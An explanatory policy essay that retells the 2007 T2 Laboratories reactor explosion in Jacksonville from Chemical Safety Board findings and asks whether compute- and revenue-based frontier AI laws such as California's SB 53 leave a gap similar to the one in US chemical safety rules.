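# Catastrophic accidents at small chemical firms, and whether rules for the largest AI developers leave a similar gap

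## The argument from small chemical firms to AI rules

On December 19, 2007, a chemical reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, a firm of 12 people in Jacksonville, Florida, killing four employees and injuring 32 other people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reported in *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) that neither of the two main US rules for preventing chemical disasters covered the reaction that ran out of control.

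Accidents like this one are also used in arguments about AI rules. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, that put their main duties on the largest developers. If 12 people outside the main chemical rules could do that much damage, the argument goes, then small AI developers outside the main AI rules could do severe damage too. T2 is an awkward example because it escaped the chemical rules through their definition of a hazard, and a big company running the same recipe would have escaped them as well.

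### Runaway reactions

An exothermic reaction gives off heat. Most reactions speed up as they get warmer, so an exothermic reaction tends to accelerate. Operators control it by cooling the vessel, often with water in a jacket around the wall.

Heating and cooling grow at different rates as the mixture gets hotter. Heat production follows the speed of the reaction, which rises with absolute temperature T roughly as e^(−E/RT), where E is the energy that molecules need in order to react and R is a constant. As a common rule of thumb, it doubles with every 10°C. Heat leaves through the wall at a rate of UA(T − Tc), where A is the wall's area, U is how readily the wall passes heat, and Tc is the coolant's temperature. This rate rises in a straight line with the mixture's temperature, while heat production rises more and more steeply. Past some temperature, the reaction makes heat faster than the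 jacket can remove it, which is called a runaway reaction. In 2006, the rate of energy release in a reactor at Synthron, a North Carolina manufacturer, more than doubled and exceeded what the reactor's condenser could remove. The explosion killed one worker and injured 14, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found.

T2 used a batch reactor, in which the whole process takes place in one vessel. Operators load fixed amounts of raw material according to a recipe and empty the vessel before starting again. If they load everything at the start, as T2 did for the step that ran away, they have no feed to shut off when the cooling fails. Larger reactors are also harder to cool because they have less wall for each litre of contents. T2's reactor held 2,450 gallons (about 9,300 litres), 9,300 times as much as a one-litre flask of the same shape, but had only about 440 times the wall area. Each litre therefore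 had around a twentieth of the cooling surface, so a recipe that stays under control in the laboratory can run away in the plant.

A reactive hazard is a danger that comes from how chemicals react under process conditions, rather than from the toxicity or flammability of a single substance. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Finds T2 Laboratories Explosion Caused by Failure of Cooling System* (2009), T2's recipe had a second, unwanted reaction that began above 390°F, slightly hotter than normal production. Nobody could have discovered this by looking up each raw material separately.

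### Lists and threshold quantities

The two US rules apply mostly according to which chemicals a process holds and how much. Process Safety Management (PSM), a workplace rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), requires employers to analyse the hazards of a process, write operating procedures, train operators and control changes. It applies where a process holds at least the threshold quantity of a listed chemical, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a similar rule, the Risk Management Program (RMP), to protect the public around a site. It lists 77 toxic and 63 flammable chemicals, along with some explosives. The EPA (1994) originally set thresholds of 500 to 20,000 pounds for the toxic chemicals and 10,000 pounds for the flammable ones. The EPA's current *List of Regulated Substances under the Risk Management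 Program* gives a threshold of 15,000 pounds for the rocket fuel 1,1-dimethylhydrazine.

Whether either rule applies does not depend on a company's head count or revenue. According to OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Small Businesses* (2017), a small business with a covered process must comply with every element of PSM. Companies that might have such a process include food, paint and plastics companies.

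A dangerous process can still fall outside the rules in two ways. There is a hazard-definition gap if the list and the definitions don't cover the danger, and a size-threshold gap if the site holds less than the threshold quantity of a listed chemical. T2 fell into the hazard-definition gap. It used no chemical that would have triggered coverage under either list, and OSHA's tests found that its reaction mixture did not meet the legal definition of a flammable liquid.

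### Training compute

Legislators who write AI laws need something to measure in place of pounds of chemicals on site. Most have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For large language models, this is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training text). By this formula, a model with one trillion parameters reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

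California's SB 53 uses that figure. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a broad, general-purpose model) with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. It has the heaviest duties, such as publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European Union has no revenue test. Its AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 operations is high-impact and lets the European Commission designate others, according to the Commission's *Article 51* page.

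Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, acknowledges this but calls compute a weak predictor of risk, partly because it doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

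1. Small chemical operators have caused severe accidents.
2. They did so partly because oversight did not reach them.
3. Frontier AI rules put their main duties on the largest developers.
4. Smaller AI developers can, or soon will, cause severe harm that such duties would make less likely.
5. So the AI rules leave a similar gap.

There is little dispute that small chemical operators have caused severe accidents, or that the AI laws put their main duties on the largest developers. The reasoning behind those laws is public. A Carnegie Endowment proposal (2025) estimates that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each and counts five to ten US firms that build them, so a rule for a handful of companies can cover the whole frontier.

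The claim that oversight did not reach the chemical firms (2) can mean several things. The law may not describe the danger, which is a hazard-definition gap, or the firm may hold too little of a chemical for the rule to apply. A rule may apply but no regulator ever checks, which is an inspection gap. Or the firm may not know about the danger or the standard way to control it, which is a knowledge gap. T2 had a knowledge gap as well as a hazard-definition gap. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the root cause was the company's failure to recognise the runaway hazard. A legal duty might have corrected this, because one of T2's own design consultants had pointed out the need for a formal hazard study, of the general kind that PSM makes compulsory, and investigators found no evidence that T2 ever did one.

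The argument depends mostly on the claim about smaller AI developers (4), which combines two claims. The first is that these developers can do severe harm. The second is that the duties now on large developers would make that harm less likely if they applied to small ones. The second does not follow from the first, because a published safety plan does little to prevent harm if the firm cannot carry it out.

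The AI rules have a gap if their main duties fall only on the largest developers and smaller ones can do severe harm that those duties would help prevent. That is true regardless of what happened in Jacksonville. The chemical accidents are evidence that such gaps occur in a mature regulatory system and that people die as a result, and they may hold lessons about how to fix them. This evidence applies to AI only to the extent that the two gaps are similar.

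The simple argument from small chemical firms to AI rules is weak on that point. SB 53 deliberately places lighter requirements on small developers, and one of its findings gives "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as an aim. The chemical rules did not cover T2's reaction because it fell outside their lists and definitions, not because T2 had few employees.

A better version of the argument starts from compute. A compute threshold measures size, but legislators use it as a proxy for danger, much as the chemical rules use a list. A model that can do great harm with little compute would fall outside the law, roughly as T2's mixture did. This version of the argument applies to large developers as well as small ones.

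### Three meanings of "small"

People who make this argument tend not to distinguish between small firms, small sites and small hazards. A small firm has few employees or little revenue. A small site is a plant of modest size, whoever owns it. A small hazard can do little harm if something goes wrong.

T2 was a small firm on a five-acre site, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board estimated that its explosion was equivalent to 1,400 pounds of TNT. Debris landed up to a mile away, and 28 of the 32 people injured were working at neighbouring businesses. A regulator who judged danger by number of employees would have ranked T2 near the bottom.

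The U.S. Chemical Safety Board has observed that many reactive accidents happened at small manufacturing sites. This gives the argument less support than it seems to, because the AI laws' revenue test applies to firms, and some of those small sites may belong to large companies. Morton International, for example, was a large company when a runaway reaction at its plant in Paterson, New Jersey, burst out of a 2,000-gallon reactor in 1998 and injured nine employees, according to the Board's *Chemical Manufacturing Incident*. The reactor was slightly smaller than the one at T2, though Morton was a far bigger company. The Board later grouped the two accidents together as cases in which people had failed to recognise a reactive hazard.

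OSHA's guide for small businesses suggests that a firm might cut its inventory to below the threshold quantity, or spread it around the site so that one release does not set off another. This can make an accident less severe, but OSHA adds that the chemicals keep the same properties and may still endanger workers. At T2, the quantity of listed chemicals gave no indication of the danger, because the reactor held nothing that counted under either list.

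The same three meanings apply to AI if the training run takes the place of the site. SB 53 has a revenue test for the firm and a compute test for the run, but neither directly measures the hazard, which is what the model can do or help someone do. A start-up with almost no revenue that trains a model on more than 10^26 operations is a small firm with a large run, and it counts as a frontier developer with the lighter set of duties. A rich pharmaceutical company that trains a modest, specialised model with dangerous capabilities in biology is a large firm with a small run and, by assumption, a large hazard. SB 53 does not cover this company, and would not even if it used more compute, because the law applies only to models "designed for generality of output". The pharmaceutical company is a closer match to T2 than the start-up is.

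Head count is an especially poor guide to the risk an AI developer poses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may all be small by that measure, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small entities can build influential and potentially risky models.

### Where the parts come from

No published work appears to compare T2, or small chemical firms in general, with the AI laws. The five steps above combine claims that different people made for different purposes.

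The argument combines findings from chemical accident investigators, whose work had nothing to do with AI, with concerns about AI rules from politicians and policy analysts. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board studied 167 serious reactive accidents between 1980 and 2001 and found that more than half involved chemicals covered by neither PSM nor RMP. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, rejected an earlier California bill partly because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered. A year later, the state legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in future and may then need another law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* raises a related concern that an early draft of New York's law might have missed small but powerful models built with a new technique.

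*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* comes closest to linking accidents at small chemical firms to AI rules. As an example of a threshold based on head count, it cites an OSHA rule that exempts businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs, and it warns against using thresholds of that type for AI. But the OSHA rule concerns record-keeping, and the discussion doesn't mention chemical accidents.

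Other industrial comparisons are common. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, compares SB 1047 with the US steamboat laws of 1838, 1852 and 1871. It discusses AI models that might fall below a threshold, but its lesson from the steamboat laws is that vague standards and scattered local inspectors failed until Congress created a central inspection service. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that borrows from nuclear safety, and mentions civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance as other models. Small chemical manufacturers are a better source than nuclear power for learning what happens at firms the rules do not reach, because nuclear power has few operators and every one of them needs a licence.

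## The 2007 explosion at T2 Laboratories

A chemical engineer and a chemist founded T2 in 1996 to blend solvents for the printing industry. They also blended a ready-made gasoline additive, methylcyclopentadienyl manganese tricarbonyl (MCMT), which raises gasoline's octane rating. In 1998 the president of the company that distributed the blend asked them to manufacture MCMT themselves, and they took two years to agree. Both owners had worked in the chemical industry, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that neither had experience with reactive processes.

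Almost everything public about the accident comes from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation, which had to reconstruct parts of what happened. The explosion killed the owner who had designed the reactor's pressure relief and the operator running the batch, and the fire burned the records T2 kept on site. At a public meeting in Jacksonville, transcribed in the Board's *T2 Laboratories Explosion and Fire* (2009), the investigators said they had instead used 48 interviews, copies of documents that people had kept elsewhere, pieces of the reactor from the surrounding woods, and laboratory tests of the recipe.

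### From patents to production

The distributor's president, who had a PhD in chemistry, gave T2's chemist patents, mostly from the late 1950s and early 1960s. The Ethyl Corporation had developed MCMT in that period and, since renamed Afton Chemical, was the only other US producer. Patents describe how to make a product but seldom how the process can go wrong. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board searched the literature and found little else on making MCMT, and nothing specific to its reactive hazards.

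The patents did contain one hint. According to an appendix to the Board's report, patent literature suggests that sodium reacts with T2's solvent slightly above T2's normal operating temperature. The appendix cites a 1960 patent, which the Board also lists among those T2 used in its research. It is not known whether either owner noticed this.

Between 2000 and 2001 the chemist ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor to work out the chemistry and find the best yield. T2 then built a full-size plant without first building a pilot plant. Money was short, so the company bought used equipment, including a 2,450-gallon reactor from 1962. A specialist firm refurbished and tested the reactor, and lowered its rated pressure from 1,200 to 600 pounds per square inch (psi). The old steel does not seem to have caused the accident, since the reactor burst at around 5,000 psi, more than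 eight times its new rating.

### The two reactions

T2 made MCMT in three steps inside the same reactor, and the accident happened in the first. Operators loaded sodium metal, a liquid hydrocarbon called methylcyclopentadiene (MCPD) and a solvent called diglyme. They heated the mixture until the sodium melted, then stirred it. Sodium takes the place of one hydrogen atom in each MCPD molecule:

2Na + 2C₆H₈ → 2NaC₆H₇ + H₂

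This gives off heat and hydrogen gas, and T2 vented the hydrogen into the air. The operators would have added manganese chloride and then carbon monoxide in later steps, but Batch 175 did not reach those steps.

T2 used diglyme only as a solvent. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board commissioned 12 small tests to find out what else it might do. In the first eight, the container was open, so some of the liquid evaporated and took heat with it. The last four used sealed 116-millilitre cells, each holding about 50 grams of material. In a sealed cell, the intended reaction in the recipe gave off heat at about 350°F (177°C), and the temperature and pressure rose gradually. Above 390°F (199°C), the unwanted second reaction began. In the final test, the pressure rose at up to 32,000 psi per minute and the temperature at up to 2,340°F (1,300°C) per minute, and the cell burst.

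The investigators identified the second reaction by running two tests without the MCPD. One test cell leaked, but in the other the sodium and diglyme had a runaway reaction on their own and burst the cell. Only one test gave a clean result, but it fits with the patent and with what chemists know about diglyme, the solvent. *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading*, from the ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable, an industry group linked to the American Chemical Society, says that diglyme decomposes at about 200°C in the presence of strong bases.

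Three chemical engineering professors published a mathematical model of the accident in 2011, and Willey, Cutlip and Fogler (2021), in *Safety Module 1*, turned it into a student exercise. The University of Michigan's *Lecture 25* gives a simplified version with just the two reactions. Its energy balance can be written as

C × dT/dt = H₁r₁ + H₂r₂ − UA(T − Tc)

Here T is the temperature of the batch and C is the heat needed to warm all of it by one degree, about 12.6 million joules per °C. The speed of the first reaction, r₁, is proportional to the concentration of MCPD multiplied by that of sodium. The speed of the second, r₂, is proportional to the concentration of diglyme. The first reaction releases heat H₁, 45,400 joules per mole, and the second releases H₂, 320,000 joules per mole. The last term is the cooling through the wall, which drops to zero when cooling fails, so the temperature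 can only rise.

A rough calculation illustrates how the first reaction could set off the second. In the Board's test recipe, one gram of the mixture contains about 0.0046 moles of sodium and 0.0032 moles of diglyme. If all the sodium reacted with MCPD, it would release about 210 joules, enough to heat the gram by about 85°C. This assumes a heat capacity of 2.5 joules per gram per degree, the figure in *Reactor Hazard Identification Case Study* (2018), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body. The solvent's reaction would release about 1,000 joules more, enough to heat the gram by about another 400°C.

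T2's operators began cooling at 360°F (182°C), 17°C below the temperature at which the second reaction starts. Without cooling, a fifth of the heat from the first reaction would be enough to close that gap. The true share would be somewhat larger, because this estimate excludes heat lost to evaporation.

Seventeen degrees is a very thin margin. The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable cites a general rule that batch reactors should stay at least 100°C below the temperature at which a known runaway begins, which would have limited T2 to about 100°C. Sodium doesn't melt until 98°C, and the reaction T2 wanted took place nearly 80 degrees above that. To follow the rule, T2 would have needed a different solvent or some other way of making MCMT, not just more care with the same recipe.

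### Why 110 test batches gave no warning

The chemist reported that he never saw extreme heating in the laboratory. There is no reason to doubt him, because the problem would not have been visible in a one-litre flask.

T2's reactor had a capacity of 9,270 litres. Each litre had about 1/21 of the cooling surface that it would have had in a one-litre vessel of the same shape, because 21 is the cube root of 9,270. The one-litre vessel would be about 15 centimetres high and 10 wide, small enough to fit on a laboratory bench.

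Now suppose each litre makes heat at a steady rate q. The temperature settles where the wall removes heat as fast as the reaction makes it:

T − Tc = qV/(UA)

V/A is 21 times larger in the plant than in the flask, so for the same reaction and an equally conductive wall, the temperature difference between the mixture and its coolant must also be 21 times larger. The boiling water in T2's jacket was at about 100°C, so a batch at 182°C was about 82 degrees hotter than its coolant. A reaction that needed an 82-degree difference in the plant would need only about 4 degrees in the flask.

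Four degrees is easy to miss in a glass vessel that is losing heat to the room. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that T2's laboratory reactor never needed cooling and sometimes needed heating. The owners did not learn that the first step had to be cooled until they ran it in the plant.

The test batches also stayed too cool to reveal the second reaction. The chemist said they never went above 380°F (193°C), which is 10°F below the temperature at which that reaction begins. Running another hundred batches the same way would not have revealed it either.

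None of this was new to engineers. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a free 1997 leaflet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), covers this effect of scale. HSE intends the leaflet for small and medium-sized chemical companies.

The usual remedy is an adiabatic test, in which the apparatus keeps nearly all the heat inside a small sample so that it behaves like the middle of a large tank. HSE includes such tests among the normal steps in assessing a reaction, and names the two types of instrument that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's laboratory used. Testing less than two ounces of material in the right apparatus revealed a hazard that 110 litre-sized batches had not. About six US laboratories sold this kind of testing in 2009, and the Board spent about $125,000 on its own. That sum paid for some of the country's leading experts to guide an accident investigation,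 so it is a poor estimate of what T2 would have paid for routine tests.

Mixing gets harder with size as well. Researchers at Newcastle University (Loss Prevention Bulletin, 2019) note that the power needed to stir at a given speed rises with the fifth power of the diameter, so a 21-fold increase in diameter requires about four million times as much power. Large reactors are therefore less well mixed and can develop hot pockets. Poor mixing probably didn't cause the December 19 explosion, because the Board concluded that uneven concentrations would have slowed T2's reaction.

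### Warning signs in production

T2 started its first full-size batch on January 9, 2004. The first step gave off unexpected heat, and T2 changed the procedure so that operators cooled the reactor during that step as well as the later ones. Batch 5 ran away, according to the written report, and Batch 10 also overheated, though less severely. At the public meeting, Robert Hall, who led the investigation, described these episodes more mildly, saying that they "didn't fully run away" and that T2 had used cooling to slow them. By either account, three of the first ten batches got hotter than the owners expected, all during the step that later led to the explosion.

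The company changed its recipe for each of those ten batches, so it could not isolate the cause. Yields ranged from nothing saleable to about 70%. In May 2004, after Batch 11, the engineer wrote to investors that the plant had started up successfully. High temperatures in the first step still spoiled occasional batches for years.

Hall compared this to the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA kept launching after seals on earlier flights had failed. In both cases people "normalized that deviation", meaning that the fault seemed more acceptable each time it didn't cause a disaster. By December 2007 T2 had made 174 batches without an explosion, which must have been more reassuring than it should have been. If each batch had a one in 60 chance of exploding, a run of 174 without an explosion would still happen about 5% of the time. At the three batches a week that T2 was then making, that risk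 would mean an explosion about every 20 weeks.

On July 28, 2005, with Batch 42, T2 increased the size of its batches by a third. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no record of any further analysis. Unlike the move out of the laboratory, this change kept the same reactor, but it reduced the safety margin in several ways. There was a third more material to release heat, while the cooling surface grew by less than a third, because a higher liquid level touches more of the side wall but no more of the bottom. There was also less room for gas. The Board's investigators said that the reactor held over six tons in the first step, and CCPS estimates the density of the hot mixture at 0.82 kilograms per litre. On those figures, the space above the liquid shrank from roughly 45% of the vessel to 30%, so the same amount of gas would raise the pressure about 1.6 times as much.

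T2 made 133 batches at the larger size before the accident, so the increase alone was not enough to cause an explosion. But it made a cooling failure more dangerous.

### Batch 175

The temperatures in this timeline come from T2's operating procedure. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board assumed that the operator followed it, but he died and no record of the batch survives.

| Time or temperature | What happened | Basis |
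|---|---|---|
| About 7:30 am | The day operator starts the batch from the control room. Another worker loads the sodium by hand and seals the reactor. | Board's account |
| About 11:00 am | The operator starts heating. | Board's account |
| 210°F (99°C) | He starts the mixer. | Inferred from the procedure |
| 300°F (149°C) | He turns off the heating, and the reaction goes on warming the batch. | Inferred from the procedure |
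| 360°F (182°C) | He starts the cooling program, but the temperature keeps rising. | Inferred from the procedure and the outcome |
| 1:23 pm | A worker calls the owners, who are off site, to report a cooling problem. | Survivors' accounts |
| 1:33 pm | The reactor bursts. | Emergency calls and witnesses |

Both owners came back within minutes. The chemist went to look for the plant mechanic, and the engineer went to the control room and then out to the reactor. Alarms were sounding. On the way, the engineer told a worker he thought there would be a fire, and he waved people away. Then he went back into the control room, a 12-foot-square concrete building 50 feet from the reactor.

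People at nearby businesses saw gas venting from the top of the reactor and heard a noise like a jet engine. Within about ten seconds the vessel exploded. The explosion killed the engineer and the operator in the control room and two workers who were leaving the reactor area. A shipping container sheltered the chemist from the blast. He had a heart attack but survived.

It may already have been too late to stop the reaction when the worker called at 1:23. CCPS estimates that T2's cooling jacket, working normally, could control the batch only up to about 200°C. In its model, a batch with no way to lose heat takes 97 minutes to reach its fastest reaction rate from 150°C, but only about 12 minutes from 200°C, which is close to the ten minutes between the call and the explosion. But nobody knows how hot the reactor was at the time of the call, and CCPS warns that these reaction rates are not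 well known.

### The cooling system

T2 cooled the reactor with city water. A single supply pipe, with one control valve, fed the bottom of a jacket around the lower three quarters of the vessel. The jacket drained through the same bottom connection. The water boiled in the jacket, and the steam escaped through an open pipe. The control program let in water intermittently, depending on how fast the temperature was rising.

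This design had many single points of failure, parts whose failure alone would stop the cooling. The supply valve could stick shut, or the drain valve could stick open and let the water run out. The compressed-air system that moved both valves could fail, or the pipe could become blocked. A faulty thermometer could give the control program a wrong reading, and minerals from the water could build up inside the jacket and insulate it.

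Employees told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that T2 used cooling parts until they broke and did no preventive maintenance. The drain valve had failed during a batch at least once since 2006. A second water source on site was not connected, so workers would have had to attach hoses by hand. Under an earlier version of the operating procedures, operators were supposed to fully open the supply valve and a manual bypass if cooling failed. The version in use in December 2007 left out this instruction.

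The Board concluded that cooling was insufficient mostly by ruling out other causes. Contaminated ingredients were unlikely because earlier batches from the same shipments had gone well, and too much sodium was unlikely because workers always loaded one pallet of four drums. Even if the operator had left the heating on, that was unlikely to be the cause, because the cooling system had more than ten times the heating system's capacity. Survivors also remembered the operator reporting a cooling problem. The evidence for a cooling failure is therefore fairly strong, but the Board never established which part failed, and there is almost no evidence for any particular fault.

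At the public meeting, a man in the audience suggested mineral scale, since Jacksonville's water is very hard. Hall replied that the investigators had no evidence of whether T2 had ever cleaned the jacket. They had examined what was left of it, but the explosion could have knocked off any scale.

A backup water supply would probably have prevented the accident if it had started in time, but once the second reaction took hold, no amount of water in the jacket would have helped. Given the cooling surface of 15 square metres and the heat-transfer rate that CCPS assumes, the jacket could remove about 750 kilowatts from a batch at 200°C. With the heat capacity in the University of Michigan model, that would offset a rise of 3 to 4°C per minute, whereas the temperature in the Board's final test rose by up to 1,300°C per minute.

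### The relief disk

The reactor had two outlets for gas. In normal operation, hydrogen left through a one-inch pipe with a valve that held the pressure at 50 psig (50 psi above atmospheric pressure). The other outlet was a four-inch emergency vent closed by a rupture disk, a plate that breaks at a set pressure. Employees said the disk was set to break at 400 psig.

According to Willey and colleagues, the reaction began making hydrogen faster than the small vent could release it, and the second reaction then added more. The disk broke at 400 psig, but by then the reactor was making gas much faster than the four-inch pipe could carry it away. The Board's test results agree with what witnesses heard. A rise of 32,000 psi per minute is about 530 psi per second, which would take the pressure from 400 to 5,000 psi in about nine seconds.

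The U.S. Chemical Safety Board calculated that a disk of the same size set to burst at 75 psig would probably have saved the reactor. The disk would have broken during the first reaction, and the MCPD and diglyme would have started to boil because liquids boil at lower temperatures under lower pressure. Boiling takes in heat, and the escaping vapour removes chemicals that would otherwise react, so the batch would probably never have reached the second reaction. CCPS puts the liquid's boiling point at 400 psig at about 270°C, some 70 degrees above the temperature at which the second reaction starts. Hall told the meeting that at 400 psi no relief device would have been big enough. The Newcastle researchers in the Loss Prevention Bulletin suspect that a vent for the full runaway would have had to be wider than the top of the reactor.

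They are also more doubtful about venting, because the escaping material is still flammable and keeps reacting. A 75-psig disk might therefore have led to a fire, which would have been bad but much better than the explosion.

T2 had reasons for choosing 400 psig, though the evidence for them is second-hand because the people responsible died. Employees said that the engineer had sized the disk for the most hydrogen he expected in normal operation. Hall added that the setting took account of the vessel's rating and the pressures T2 wanted in all three steps. In the third step, operators bubbled carbon monoxide through the mixture under pressure, and a 75 psig setting might have been too low for that. If so, using one vessel for all three steps may have led T2 to choose a setting that was useless in the first.

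### The damage

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board estimated from the damage to buildings that the explosion was equivalent to about 1,400 pounds of TNT. This compares only the blast, since a bursting reactor full of flammable liquid doesn't behave exactly like TNT. People felt the explosion 15 miles away in downtown Jacksonville.

A 2,000-pound piece of the reactor's top bent a railway track and damaged a building 400 feet away. Two steel columns landed about 1,000 feet away in opposite directions along the road. The Board counted 32 damaged structures, and windows broke as far as 1,700 feet from the plant. The city condemned buildings used by four neighbouring businesses, one of which, a trucking company, closed permanently.

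The explosion killed four of the eight T2 employees on site and injured the other four, one of whom spent months in hospital. It also injured 28 members of the public, 27 of them at nine nearby businesses. Cuts and bruises were the most common injuries off site, and seven people reported hearing loss. Flying glass, furniture and pieces of buildings caused many of the injuries.

The explosion could easily have been worse, because 118 people were working within 1,000 feet of the reactor. The blast wrecked the trucking company's office trailer, 250 feet away, shortly after the staff had gone home early for the holidays. The Board thought that anyone inside would probably have been killed or seriously injured. About 90 firefighters fought the fire for hours, and none was hurt.

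### Causes

The Board identified T2's failure to recognise the runaway hazard as the root cause. It also named two contributing causes. The cooling system had no backup, and the relief system could not cope with a runaway. Both follow largely from the root cause. An engineer who thinks normal hydrogen production is the worst case will size the vent for it, and will see a cooling failure as a threat only to the batch.

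U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigators believed that T2's owners knew about the first reaction but not the second. Early batches had shown the owners that the first step could overheat, so they added cooling and then depended on it completely. They also never acted on a consultant's advice to carry out a hazard study. Although this looks careless, the investigators found that T2 had spent money on protection against the hazards it did know about. The best evidence that the owners did not know about the second reaction is that the engineer, who expected a fire, went back to a room 50 feet from the reactor.

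The second reaction was already known. Hall said that Afton, which had been making MCMT since the late 1950s, was "fully aware of the behavior of this material". The Board found no public record of an accident at Afton, though it did not investigate the company and could not say how it controlled the hazard. Afton was a large company, but it also had about half a century of experience with MCMT, compared with T2's four years. The patents T2 worked from were mostly about how to make the product.

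## Why the safety rules did not reach T2

Neither PSM nor RMP required T2's owners to look for the reaction that destroyed their plant. This fits the argument's second premise, that small chemical operators caused severe accidents partly because oversight did not reach them. But a firm can fall outside oversight for several reasons, and only some of them relate to its size.

### Telling the gaps apart

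One way to sort the cases is by what would close each gap. A regulator closes a hazard-definition gap by rewriting the list of chemicals or the legal description of the danger, and a size-threshold gap by lowering the threshold. An inspection gap requires only that an inspector visit, since the rule already applies. Telling the operator about the danger, or about the test that would reveal it, can close a knowledge gap without any change in the law.

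Non-compliance is a separate problem, in which a rule applies and the operator breaks it. It often accompanies an inspection gap, because a firm that nobody inspects can break a rule for years. It can also result from a knowledge gap, because people break rules they have never heard of. But it is not evidence of a gap in the law, and a better list of chemicals would not prevent it.

### The hazard definition

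PSM covers listed chemicals, large amounts of flammable gas or liquid, and the making of explosives or fireworks in any quantity. T2 had no listed chemicals and made no explosives, so only flammability could have brought it under PSM. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, OSHA's test of the first-step mixture ruled that out.

The legal test was the flashpoint, the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour for a flame to ignite it. A liquid counted as flammable if its flashpoint was below 100°F (38°C), with an exception for some mixtures. Flashpoint is a reasonable measure of how easily a spill will catch fire, but it has almost nothing to do with how sodium and diglyme react in a closed vessel at 390°F.

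OSHA's test covered only the first step, but the accident happened in that step. T2 also kept solvents on site, which burned for hours after the explosion. These would not have brought the plant under PSM either if T2 stored them in ordinary unpressurised tanks below their boiling point, because PSM exempts such storage. OSHA lists no exception for small firms. Its other exceptions are for retailers, fuel that a workplace burns for its own use, oil and gas drilling, and remote sites where nobody normally works. RMP did not apply because T2 neither used nor made anything on the EPA's list.

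Congress had asked for broader coverage in 1990, when it told OSHA to cover "highly reactive" substances as well as toxic, flammable and explosive ones, and told the EPA to take reactivity into account. According to *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), a U.S. Chemical Safety Board study of past accidents and the rules, OSHA took its reactive chemicals from a 1975 National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) guide that rated the instability of substances from 0 to 4. OSHA listed the 38 chemicals rated 3 or 4. The NFPA had designed these ratings for emergency crews. They describe how a substance behaves by itself or with water, not how it behaves when a manufacturer heats it with something else.

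The EPA listed no chemicals for their reactivity. It told the Board that it had "insufficient technical information for developing criteria" to identify them. The difficulty was real, because reactivity depends on temperature, pressure, concentration and whatever else is in the vessel, so a regulator cannot look it up one substance at a time. Listing diglyme would have covered T2 largely by chance, along with many companies that use the solvent safely. The Board itself concluded that no list of single chemicals can cover reactive hazards properly.

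### Quantity thresholds

In 2007, T2's reactor held more than 12,000 pounds of material in the first step. This was above the PSM threshold for flammable liquids, so PSM would have applied if the mixture had counted as one. The batches before July 2005, including Batch 5, which had a runaway reaction, were a quarter smaller, at around 9,000 pounds. Even if the mixture had counted as a flammable liquid, those batches would have fallen below the threshold, assuming the process contained no other flammables.

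A firm that makes small batches can stay outside PSM in just this way, and it may be doing the same chemistry as a larger plant that PSM covers. Thresholds do have a sound purpose. Less material releases less energy, and a rule without any threshold would apply to every workshop with a can of petrol. But the reach of an explosion shrinks more slowly than the stock does. By the usual scaling rule, the distance d at which a blast reaches a given pressure varies with the cube root of its energy E:

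d ∝ E^(1/3)

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board estimated that the T2 blast produced a pressure of 1 psi, which can badly damage a house, as far as 511 feet from the reactor. With half the energy, that distance would have been about 406 feet, and the area within it would have been 63% as large.

This helps to explain why OSHA, when it suggests that small businesses cut their stock below the threshold, warns that they still have a legal duty to provide a safe workplace. A firm that goes from 11,000 pounds of a flammable liquid to 9,000 drops out of PSM altogether, but it reduces the reach of a possible blast by only 6 or 7%.

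### Rules that did apply

Some rules did apply to T2. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act requires companies to send state and local emergency planners a yearly report of any "extremely hazardous substances" on site. MCMT is on this law's list, which is separate from RMP's. T2 sent in its reports every year but left out MCMT, even though it made thousands of pounds of it per batch and stored thousands more.

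The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought the omission was probably an oversight by a consultant, who had compiled the reports from T2's list of raw materials and did not know that the company was making a toxic product. T2's owners did know, so the company had failed to comply, though perhaps innocently. The omission had little to do with the explosion, because firefighters would have learned from a complete report what was on site, but not how the first step of the process could run out of control. T2 had reported its sodium, so the fire department had drilled for sodium fires, and on the day of the explosion it found the company's safety data sheets on T2's website.

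T2 also built its plant without some of the permits it needed, although the land was zoned for heavy industry. The Board does not say which permits were missing, or whether an official reviewing the applications would have asked about the chemistry.

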